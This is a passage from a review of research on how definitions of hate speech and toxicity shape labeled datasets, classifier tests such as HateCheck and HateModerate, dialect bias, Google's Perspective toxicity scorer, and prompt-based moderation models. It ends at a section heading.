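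The pattern affected the models too. Parmar and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of the language model T5 only on questions that followed the pattern. On the six datasets where they tested both sizes, the smaller model scored 16% lower on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, and the larger one scored 8% lower. When the models were trained on all the questions, the differences shrank to about 10% and 3%.

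None of these tasks involved a contested concept. People may get the length of a football game wrong, but their values don't lead them to disagree about it. The nearest parallel is a collection such as the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, for which people wrote hateful comments on purpose. If their guidelines had shown only slurs against minorities, they might have written little else, and a classifier would have had few examples of polite or indirect hatred to learn from. Raters who label existing posts can't change the mix of texts. Examples might still influence which posts they call hateful, but Parmar and colleagues' results aren't evidence either way.

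### Errors that better models do not fix

Researchers usually judge a classifier by how well it matches expert labels. If the experts worked from guidelines with a gap, a classifier can inherit the gap and still score well. In Halterman and Keith's simulation of protests and votes, a more accurate model did nothing to remove the error that came from a codebook silent about violence. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler calculation that they also describe, which estimates what share of news articles report a protest. It corrects the model's labels with a random sample that experts have labeled as well:

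corrected share = model's share in all articles − (model's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample)

Because the sample is random, the model's share in the sample equals, on average, its share in all articles. These two shares cancel out, leaving the experts' share. The model's quality affects only how much the estimate varies between samples.

For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 articles report peaceful protests and 500 report riots. A researcher wants to count only peaceful protests but forgets to write this down, and the experts count both. A model that matched the experts perfectly would estimate 15%. A worse model that missed a fifth of these articles would estimate 12%, and the correction would add the missing three points. Both final estimates are 15%, although the share the researcher wanted to measure is 10%.

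The gap can reverse a finding. If a peaceful protest raises a party's vote by one point and a riot lowers it by four, the average effect of the 1,000 peaceful protests and 500 riots is (1,000 × 1 − 500 × 4) / 1,500, or about −0.67 points. The researcher would conclude that protests reduce the party's vote.

Halterman and Keith generated their data with a formula and produced the "model" labels by adding random errors to the expert ones, without using any texts or training a model. The simulation therefore shows what follows from its assumptions, but not how often real codebooks have gaps that matter.

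They offer two tests of whether a codebook is complete. It should settle every aspect that specialists consider relevant, and two experts working only from the codebook should agree almost perfectly. The first test is more useful for hate speech, because experts can also agree when they share an assumption that the codebook doesn't state. Khurana and colleagues' five choices could serve as the list of relevant aspects.

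### Old models and missing replications

Most of the models in these experiments are old and small. ResNet-50, BERT, ALBERT and T5 date from 2015 to 2019, and the larger T5 that Parmar and colleagues used has 770 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots have. The results for T5 suggest that larger models depend less on accidental patterns in their training data. But a consistent difference between two sets of labels is part of what the models are trained to learn, so a more capable model may reproduce it more exactly. It could also pick up distinctions that BERT misses, such as which groups a rule leaves out.

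Newer studies mostly address other questions. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, returned to the same 3,000 tweets with seven language models as raters. Changes in task design moved the models' labels 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as changes in layout had moved people's, although the designs were not identical. They left training classifiers on the results to future work. Mamaev and Vergani (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, changed the definition itself, but they too studied the labels that language models give. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) does train recent language models on many hate speech datasets, but those datasets differ in both texts and definitions, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

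No study seems to have changed only the definition of a contested concept, collected human labels under each version, and trained a recent model on each set. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) provide some of the material for one in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*. They relabeled an existing collection of offensive tweets under new guidelines for abuse, so the same tweets now have two sets of labels. But offensiveness and abuse are different concepts, so classifiers trained on the two sets ought to differ. A cleaner test would use two definitions of hate speech that differ in one clause, such as whether dominant groups count, and enough comments about those groups for a model to learn the clause. Labeling time may be one reason nobody seems to have run this test, since Korre and colleagues' experts needed hours to judge 100 tweets.

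## Tests of whether trained classifiers follow their datasets' definitions

Someone who has only a finished classifier can test it against its definition by writing sentences whose correct label under that definition is obvious and checking how it labels them. Developers usually hold back some of the labeled posts from training, often a tenth, and check whether the classifier reproduces their labels. Those posts come from the same sample and the same raters as the training posts, so they have the same gaps, and a classifier that has learned a shortcut, such as looking for slurs, can still score well.

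### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) based *HateCheck* on a software engineering method that tests one function of a program at a time. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people at organizations that deal with online hate, and wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short sentences. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats and dehumanization. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". The researchers made most of the sentences by filling in templates with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

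They then fine-tuned one BERT classifier on Davidson's dataset and another on Founta's, and counted every label other than hate speech as "not hateful".

| Test | Correct label | Correct, trained on Davidson | Correct, trained on Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87% | 76% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60% | 41% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group | Not hateful | 40% | 33% |
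| Neutral mentions of a group | Not hateful | 21% | 59% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 13% | 12% |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 27% | 33% |

Overall, the classifiers labeled 63% and 60% of the HateCheck sentences correctly. Labeling every sentence hateful would have been correct 69% of the time. On held-out posts from their own datasets, both classifiers had a macro F1 of about 0.70. Macro F1 is the average of each category's F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses items in that category or wrongly adds items to it. The published accuracies imply a macro F1 of about 0.56 on HateCheck for both. Part of this drop may come from the difference in the share of hateful items, which was about 5% in the original posts and 69% in HateCheck.

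Davidson's definition doesn't single out women, yet the classifier trained on his dataset labeled only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, against 69 to 74% for each of the other six groups. His raters tended to treat sexist terms as offensive rather than hateful, and the classifier probably learned this. Founta's definition names disability, but the classifier trained on that dataset labeled only 37% of the sentences about disabled people correctly, its worst result for any group. Both classifiers started from the same model, so these differences probably come from the training data.

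HateCheck avoids contested cases by design. Röttger and colleagues left out hateful humor because their interviewees did not agree on it. They also dropped any sentence for which fewer than four of five raters chose the intended label, along with every other sentence from the same template. Agreement among raters was already high before those removals (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93). A classifier can therefore pass HateCheck regardless of how it labels disputed cases. HateCheck also judges every classifier by one definition, so a classifier that correctly followed a narrower definition would lose points.

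### Adapting the test to each definition

Khurana and colleagues' procedure, DefVerify, changes the correct answers to match the definition. The researchers first break the definition into aspects, using the criteria they had proposed earlier. They leave out the criterion about the speaker because the test sentences don't identify who is speaking. They then mark each aspect as included, excluded or not mentioned.

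Khurana and colleagues also tagged the HateCheck sentences with these aspects and added sentences about men and white people. The correct label for "White people are scum" then depends on the definition behind the classifier's training data. Because the sentences are simple, they expect a classifier to get at least about 80% of them right for each aspect that its definition settles. They set no expectation for aspects that the definition leaves out. When a classifier falls short, they search its training data for related keywords, count the matching examples and check how raters labeled them.

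The guidelines for the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, for example, exclude men and white people as targets, list 29 identities to focus on, and cover insults, threats, dehumanization and support for hateful organizations. A classifier trained on it should therefore catch attacks on all the minorities in HateCheck, whether the sentence uses a slur, a stereotype or just the group's name, and should not flag attacks on men or white people.

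Khurana and colleagues trained two small language models, fBERT and RoBERTa, five times each on the dataset's 41,255 examples. Nearly all the resulting classifiers reached a macro F1 of at least 0.8 on the dataset's own test examples. On the adapted HateCheck, they did well on most aspects and correctly did not flag attacks on men as hateful, but they did flag attacks on white people.

The classifier seems to have learned that the word "white" is itself a sign of hate. In the keyword search, 746 training examples containing "white" were labeled "hate" and 394 were not. Many of these examples assert white superiority, which the guidelines count as hate. Examples with "man" were more evenly split, with 202 of 376 labeled "not hate". Even if the raters applied the exclusion perfectly, the classifier may have failed to learn it because too few examples distinguished racism by white people from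 insults to them. Khurana and colleagues did not count the insults, so this explanation is a guess.

### Results for six datasets

The researchers applied the same steps to five other datasets. One of them, HateXplain, defines hate speech only through a list of target groups, which includes men and white people.

| Dataset | Dominant groups in the definition | Classifier on attacks on dominant groups | Classifier on other aspects |
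|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Generated | Excluded | Ignores men, wrongly flags white people | Good on most |
| Waseem and Hovy | Excluded | Correctly ignores them | Poor on race, gender and nationality |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Included | Misses many | Misses many attacks on minorities; good on violence |
| HateXplain | Included | Misses most | Misses most hate of every kind |
| Davidson | Not mentioned | No expectation | Good on violence, average on hatred and insults |
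| Founta | Not mentioned | No expectation | Average on hatred and insults; many false alarms |

Four of the definitions specify whether attacks on dominant groups count, but only the classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset handled attacks on both men and white people as their definition required. This is weak evidence that they follow the definition, because they also missed most attacks on women, and a classifier that flags almost nothing will leave excluded content unflagged whatever its definition says.

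Ordinary test scores showed little sign of these problems. Classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset had a macro F1 of about 0.8 on its own test posts, as high as for the Dynamically Generated dataset. Yet when HateCheck sentences attacked people for their race, these classifiers mostly labeled the sentences sexist. The training data help explain this. Only 64 of almost 17,000 tweets contain the word "black", and raters marked 11 of those as racist. Fewer than 1% of the tweets mention trans people, and two of these are labeled sexist. Several tweets labeled sexist contain phrases such as "I'm not sexist" or "#sexist", which a classifier could use as a shortcut.

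In Measuring Hate Speech, the search found 528 comments that mention men, 120 of them labeled hateful. This is weaker evidence, because many of the other 408 may not attack men. A keyword count can show that examples are scarce, but not whether the classifier relied on them. Khurana and colleagues suggest tracing individual predictions back to the training examples that influenced them most, but did not do this themselves. Most of the datasets also come without full guidelines or individual raters' labels, so outsiders can't tell whether a rater ignored a clause or never saw it.

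Khurana and colleagues tested whether classifiers do better on other datasets with similar definitions, as they should if definitions shape classifiers strongly, and found that they did not. Classifiers trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset caught the most hate speech in all the other datasets, whatever the definition, including about 90% of it in Davidson's dataset and 95% in HateXplain. The comparison counted only the hateful posts caught, not false alarms, so it favors classifiers that flag many posts. Even so, it suggests that a dataset's size and balance can matter more than its definition.

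### What happens without the "offensive" category

Khurana and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Davidson, Founta and HateXplain datasets after removing the posts labeled offensive or abusive. Accuracy on HateCheck rose for most aspects. One possible explanation is that including this category makes it harder for classifiers to learn to recognize hate speech.

*Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection* (Kim, 2025) shows the effect of removing the offensive category, a change that improved the HateCheck score but also removed the main distinction in Davidson's definition. A classifier trained on all three of Davidson's categories labeled 91% of test tweets correctly but found only 43% of the hate speech, and labeled nearly half of it "offensive". Trained and tested without the offensive tweets, the same model found 87% of the hate speech, and 93% of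 the tweets it flagged were hateful. When Kim put the offensive tweets back into the test, this second classifier called 1,553 of the 1,912 offensive tweets hateful, and only 8% of the tweets it flagged were hateful.

Kim also found mistakes in the test. Khurana and colleagues had added about 120 offensive sentences to HateCheck and reclassified some of the original ones, but a number of the sentences they counted as offensive were harmless. Kim and two supervisors relabeled 254 sentences as hateful, offensive or clean. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.62, far below the 0.93 for HateCheck's original two labels, although the figures come from different sentences. Sorting sentences into three categories brought back some of the disagreement that Röttger and colleagues had worked to exclude.

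### Testing classifiers against Facebook's rules

*HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a platform's policy as the standard, with examples for each of the 41 rules in Facebook's hate speech policy of November 2022. Students searched existing datasets for posts that break each rule, and other students checked the matches. They found very few examples for some rules, including only three for the rule against offering to change people's sexual orientation. The researchers filled such gaps with sentences that they or a language model wrote. The collection has 7,704 examples, including harmless ones that resemble violations.

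Researchers tested four widely used detectors: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool, and two public models based on RoBERTa. Facebook sorted its rules into tiers, the first covering the most severe attacks.

| Tier of rules | Violations missed, average of four | Harmless examples flagged, average of four | Violations missed, OpenAI | Harmless examples flagged, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
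| 1 (such as dehumanization) | 34% | 47% | 22% | 31% |
| 2 | 34% | 52% | 30% | 24% |
| 3 | 59% | 38% | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 52% | 36% | 46% | 17% |

The rules that detectors missed most often included those against economic exclusion and against comparing people to certain objects. For example, most of the detectors failed to flag "MAKE WOMEN PROPERTY AGAIN!!!!" Zheng and colleagues conclude that the detectors prioritize severe violations. The detectors may instead have learned other definitions, which overlap with Facebook's on threats and dehumanization but not on its more unusual rules. Google and OpenAI did not build their tools to enforce Facebook's policy, so these failures show a mismatch between the tools and that policy. DefVerify, by contrast, tests whether a classifier follows its own dataset's definition.

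Zheng and colleagues trained one RoBERTa classifier on nine existing datasets and another on the same data plus half of HateModerate, whose examples are matched to Facebook's rules. Adding those examples cut the share of violations missed from 45% to 22% on the other half of HateModerate, and from 44% to 19% on HateCheck. HateModerate includes 457 sentences taken from HateCheck, which may account for some of the improvement on HateCheck. The overall error rate on three older test sets hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed that the classifier now followed Facebook's rules much better.

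Matching posts to rules required judgment. Agreement on whether a hateful example matched a rule was only 0.52 (Krippendorff's alpha), and the researchers discarded every example on which a checker disagreed. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reused the collection and excluded another 175 sentences because they broke more than one rule. Meta dropped some of the rules in January 2025, so a detector that scored perfectly on HateModerate would still enforce rules that are no longer in the policy.

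### Errors on African American English

Some errors show up only when researchers compare groups of speakers. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose vocabulary is typical of either Black or white neighborhoods in the United States, according to a language model built with census data. The table gives the share of tweets that received each label.

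| Training data and label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016), sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Golbeck and colleagues, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

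Nobody had labeled these tweets for abuse, so the ratios could partly reflect real differences in content. Sap and colleagues also used labeled tweets, so they could check for mistakes. Among tweets that raters had judged inoffensive, their classifier, trained on Davidson's dataset, flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier therefore went beyond the raters' own judgments.

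The sample probably explains part of the gap. One reclaimed racial slur is 15 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones, and researchers who search for words from a hate speech lexicon will collect many tweets written in the dialect. In such a sample, ordinary features of the dialect can become associated with abuse. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing that slur, the ratio for Founta's "abusive" label fell from 2.2 to 1.3. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the ratio for Founta's "hateful" label rose to 2.7, so the frequency of such words can't explain the whole gap.

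Raters also contribute to the bias, since they are less likely to call a tweet offensive when told about its dialect. Choosing different raters may not be enough to remove it. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled much of Waseem's 2016 dataset, but the classifier trained on it still marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

The gap appears in all five datasets even though their definitions differ, so no single wording can be responsible. An omission that most of the definitions share could be, and hardly any of them tell raters to consider who is speaking. Davidson's separation of hate speech from offensive language seems to have had some effect. Among tweets with the reclaimed slur, the classifier trained on his dataset labeled 58% of the Black-aligned ones hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones. It labeled more of the Black-aligned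 tweets offensive, so a platform that removes both categories would still delete them.

These findings don't show how much of the gap each cause explains. Training a second classifier on labels from raters who knew the dialect would have isolated one part of the raters' contribution, but Sap and colleagues did not do this. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) instead changed the training method so that the classifier learned to recognize toxic language while relying less on signs of the dialect. False alarms on African American English fell substantially, with little loss in overall performance. Some of the gap therefore came from the classifier's unnecessary reliance on dialect, which they reduced without changing the definition or the labels.

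### From test sentences to real posts

HateCheck sentences average nine words and have no surrounding conversation. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) later supported this warning, finding that moderation models averaged a macro F1 of 0.92 on machine-written sentences in the style of HateCheck but did much worse on real tweets.

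Failing is more informative, because a classifier that misclassifies "No Muslim deserves to die" is unlikely to get a subtler version right. Harmless sentences remain difficult for newer models. Melis and colleagues found that Llama-3, a language model from 2024, misclassified 94% of the replies that quote hate to condemn it. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which extends the method to Southeast Asian languages, models caught nearly all the openly hateful Vietnamese sentences but correctly classified only 25 to 63% of the harmless sentences with profanity.

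*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports tests of automatic systems, including the language model GPT-5.1, on real tweets in several languages. Every system either flagged large amounts of harmless content or missed much of the hate speech. The trained classifiers still usually ranked hateful tweets near the top. A platform could use them to choose what human reviewers see first, and the reviewers would apply the written definition themselves, but only to the posts they had time to read. In a simulation using the numbers of moderators that platforms have reported, this arrangement reduced users' exposure to hate speech by about a quarter.

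## How one definition of toxicity spread through a shared scoring tool

Researchers built most of the classifiers in those tests for a single study. Perspective, the toxicity scorer that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, spread one definition of toxicity much more widely. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to measure online discussion in 50 of these papers, to filter language models' training text in 29, and to evaluate language models in 61.

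### How raters' answers became a score

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition combines a judgment about tone with a prediction about readers. Insults that friends trade for fun may meet the first condition but not the second. A courteous argument that women should lose the vote might drive people away, but it would count as toxic only if the rater also found it unreasonable.

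Raters answered a slightly different question, whether a comment was likely to make "you" leave, according to Lucy Vasserman's slides on Jigsaw's work, *Conversation—AI*. They therefore reported their own reactions, as in descriptive labeling, while the tool's users got a score that looked like a property of the comment.

Hartmann and colleagues point to a larger mismatch between the published definition, which requires both conditions, and Jigsaw's instructions, which let raters call a comment toxic if it met either one. An early web page by Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, also joined the two with "or". The question in Vasserman's slides requires both conditions, so the instructions may have varied between labeling projects. The difference matters because rude content doesn't always drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing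 toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media.

The definition's wording also changed when others restated it. *GLaM* (2021), which presents a Google language model, describes Perspective as scoring text that is rude, disrespectful "or otherwise likely" to make people want to leave. Under that wording, rude text counts as toxic even if it is unlikely to make anyone leave.

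Perspective scores each comment between 0 and 1. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains the score using a public data set in which each comment was typically shown to 3 to 10 raters. If seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic. A high score therefore means that many readers would object, even if only mildly. An ordinary insult that everyone notices should score higher than a vicious one that only half the raters recognize.

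The meaning of a score also depends on how common toxic comments are. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that collection were toxic, which is odds of 7 to 3. On a forum with similar comments, but where only 5% are toxic, the odds would be 19 times lower, or 7 to 57, so only about 11% of the comments scoring 0.7 would be toxic. Many researchers nevertheless applied a fixed cutoff, such as 0.5 or 0.7, to whatever text they were studying.

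### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Jigsaw's early models gave high toxicity scores to sentences that named certain groups but were not rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "I am a gay man". Vasserman's slides list "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which scored 0.82, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam", which scored 0.46. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) describes toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

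Dixon and colleagues, who all worked at Jigsaw, traced the errors to the sample. Raters had labeled 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where people often used words such as "gay" as insults. The last column of the table is an estimate that combines the word frequencies with the 9.6% share of toxic comments in the researchers' test set.

| Word | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it | Comments with the word that are toxic |
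|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| Homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| White | 0.9% | 0.7% | about 12% |
| Heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

More than half of the comments containing "gay" were labeled toxic, so the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, no matter how well the raters had applied the definition.

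Jigsaw kept the definition but changed the training data. It added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly, matched by length because short comments were more often toxic. False alarm rates then varied 29% less between identity terms, and the model distinguished toxic comments from others about as well as before. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages didn't help.

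That test used artificial sentences such as "I am a" followed by the name of a group. Vasserman's slides report mixed results on real comments, with some improvement on short ones but remaining bias. To support further work, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of nearly 2 million rated comments, 450,000 of them marked for the identities they mention. Jigsaw also ran a public competition on the problem that drew more than 3,000 teams.

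### Scoring and steering language models

Perspective became the basis of a widely used test for language models, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had models continue the first half. They scored the continuations with Perspective and treated scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. Even when the opening was harmless, the five models tested, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, had a 44 to 60% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

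Gehman and colleagues relied on an automatic tool because they had too much text for people to read. They judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, and their judgments matched the tool's scores on 80%. They also used the test to compare ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Further training on non-toxic web text cut the chance of a toxic continuation after a harmless opening from 48% to 23%. PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model while it writes, cut it to 17%.

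In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, says that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used the test. Developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text before training.

A definition written for comments fits these purposes awkwardly. A web page in a training collection usually isn't part of a discussion that a reader could leave, and neither is a machine's completion of a sentence. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) kept the definition to compare their results with earlier work, but warned that Perspective was being used outside its intended purpose.

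### What lower scores cost

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company, trained copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on web text after removing every document that Perspective scored above a chosen limit. The last two columns give the chance that Perspective rates at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

| Highest score allowed in training | Documents kept | After a harmless opening | After a toxic opening |
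|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering made the models worse at predicting text. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, or with its natural logarithm, called loss. Both are lower when a model predicts better. Under the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.9 on documents that Perspective scored as toxic, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. Worse prediction of toxic text was partly the aim, but loss also rose by 0.17 on the documents with the lowest toxicity scores, which raises perplexity by about 19%. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered one a third of its size.

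Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised both losses, but the loss for women rose more. Sentences about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68) but had the largest increase of any ethnic group. Tweets in African American English already had a higher loss than those in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

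Human raters confirmed that the filtered models were less toxic. They disagreed with Perspective mainly about the texts that still scored high, and after the strongest interventions they judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Once most of the toxic text was gone, much of the remaining score came from Perspective's errors, and a developer who kept trying to lower it might only have taught the model to avoid writing about gay people.

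*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with four ways of steering GPT-2. All four relied on labels from Jigsaw's public comment collection, so the definition could reach a model through those labels even if its developers never used Perspective. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

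To test the effect of dialect, Xu and colleagues used tweets that said the same thing in African American English and white-aligned English. Even before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. As they strengthened one steering method, GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. This result is extreme, and they used a much weaker setting for their main comparison because GeDi's default made perplexity almost infinite. But people who compared the models' continuations also noticed a difference, preferring GeDi's for staying on topic only half as often when the opening was in African American English. This test used only 50 openings per dialect.

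Some of this loss may be acceptable. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity of its own, so it shouldn't use reclaimed slurs even if members of a group can. That argument could justify making a model less likely to write some tweets in African American English, but not making it worse at Wikipedia sentences about Hispanic Americans. Xu and colleagues also worry that speakers of the dialect might have to change how they write for a chatbot to understand them. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's, so the effects may be a different size in current models.

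### New scores for old text

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used it to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts openings (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although neither the text nor the published definition had changed.

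They also rescored the output of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place because its old score had come from an earlier version of Perspective. A model could therefore appear safer than another only because it was tested later.

The newer scores may well have been better. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement model that Jigsaw trained on 38 million human-labeled records and tested for identity bias. Slurs and coded language also change, so a scorer that nobody updates will start to miss new ones. But Jigsaw did not let researchers choose an older version, so they could not tell whether a change in scores came from the language models or from the tool.

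### The case for a common yardstick and the closure

Perspective was free, returned a score in a tenth of a second, and covered 18 languages. It let laboratories compare results, which Fortuna and colleagues wanted shared categories to do, and without it many more people would have had to read abuse for a living. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective performed poorly on real-world data, but better than academic hate speech models. They also point out that its failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and this doesn't mean it was worse than closed competitors.

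But a single score hides disagreement about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that participants disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. Researchers also used the score to measure other concepts. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of political incivility in tweets by members of Congress, in which Perspective reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human labels. They also cite an abusive word that scored 0.97 in English but 0.10 in Hindi.

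Critics' strongest objection is to developers using Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the resulting model. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people, the filter removes them, and the model learns to write fewer of them. The same error improves the model's grade, because a model that avoids the subject triggers fewer false alarms. Having human raters check a sample, as Welbl and colleagues did, can expose the problem.

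The case for a shared measure depends on its staying the same, but Perspective changed while keeping its name. Numbered versions that researchers could return to would have preserved most of the benefit while letting Jigsaw correct errors. They would also have made clear which raters' judgments a score represented, though they would not have settled whether Jigsaw's definition of toxicity was the right one.

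Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool, and it offers no help with moving to a replacement. After that date, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to rescore old text or check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and rater guidelines. They want any successor to be independent of the companies whose models it evaluates, with numbered versions, public instructions for raters, and scores that reflect how much people agree.

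The existing alternatives meet only some of these requirements. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it will keep Jigsaw's idea of toxicity in use after Perspective closes. OpenAI's moderation tool has fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models for moderation that take a written policy along with each text, so whoever writes the policy sets the definition. Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers track versions of these policies no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

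## Experiments that change the definition in a language model's prompt

A platform that uses a model such as ShieldGemma can change its definition without relabeling any comments. A developer edits the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers, and runs the model again. Researchers can do the same while keeping the comments, the model and the rest of the prompt fixed. Their experiments therefore isolate the effect of the definition better than a comparison of two datasets does, and are easy enough to repeat with a dozen definitions.

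### Putting the rule in the prompt

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, describe how this practice changes moderation. Previously, policy experts wrote the guidelines, and a separate engineering team trained a classifier to apply them using labeled data. Now the guidelines themselves go into the prompt, sometimes with examples of posts that do and don't break them. The two teams have to work more closely together because a policy expert who rewrites a sentence also changes what the model does. Human moderators still oversee the models' decisions.

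In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), anyone can download and are trained to reason from whatever policy the user supplies. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that users can change a rule in hours instead of weeks. The larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, against 43.2% for GPT-5. As CometAPI's *GPT-OSS-Safeguard* explains, the model receives several policies at once and gets credit only if it is right under all of them. This is part of why the scores look low. A model that was independently right 86% of the time under each of five policies would score 47%. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labels can still do better on some complex risks.

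A model that reads the policy in its prompt may still be trained on labels. At Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, gave models an instruction, a policy and a post, and trained them further by rewarding good answers, including answers that matched expert labels. These labels are slow to get because reviewers need a couple of months of training, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week. Models trained with rewards on a few hundred examples often did as well as models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. A system built this way has two versions of the rule, one in its prompt and one learned from the labels, and they can conflict if the platform later edits only the prompt.

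*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation involves deliberation, appeals and interpreting a community's values as well as applying rules, and that a policy in a prompt supplies none of these three. The experiments below test only whether the model applies the rule it was given.

### How much labels change when the definition doesn't

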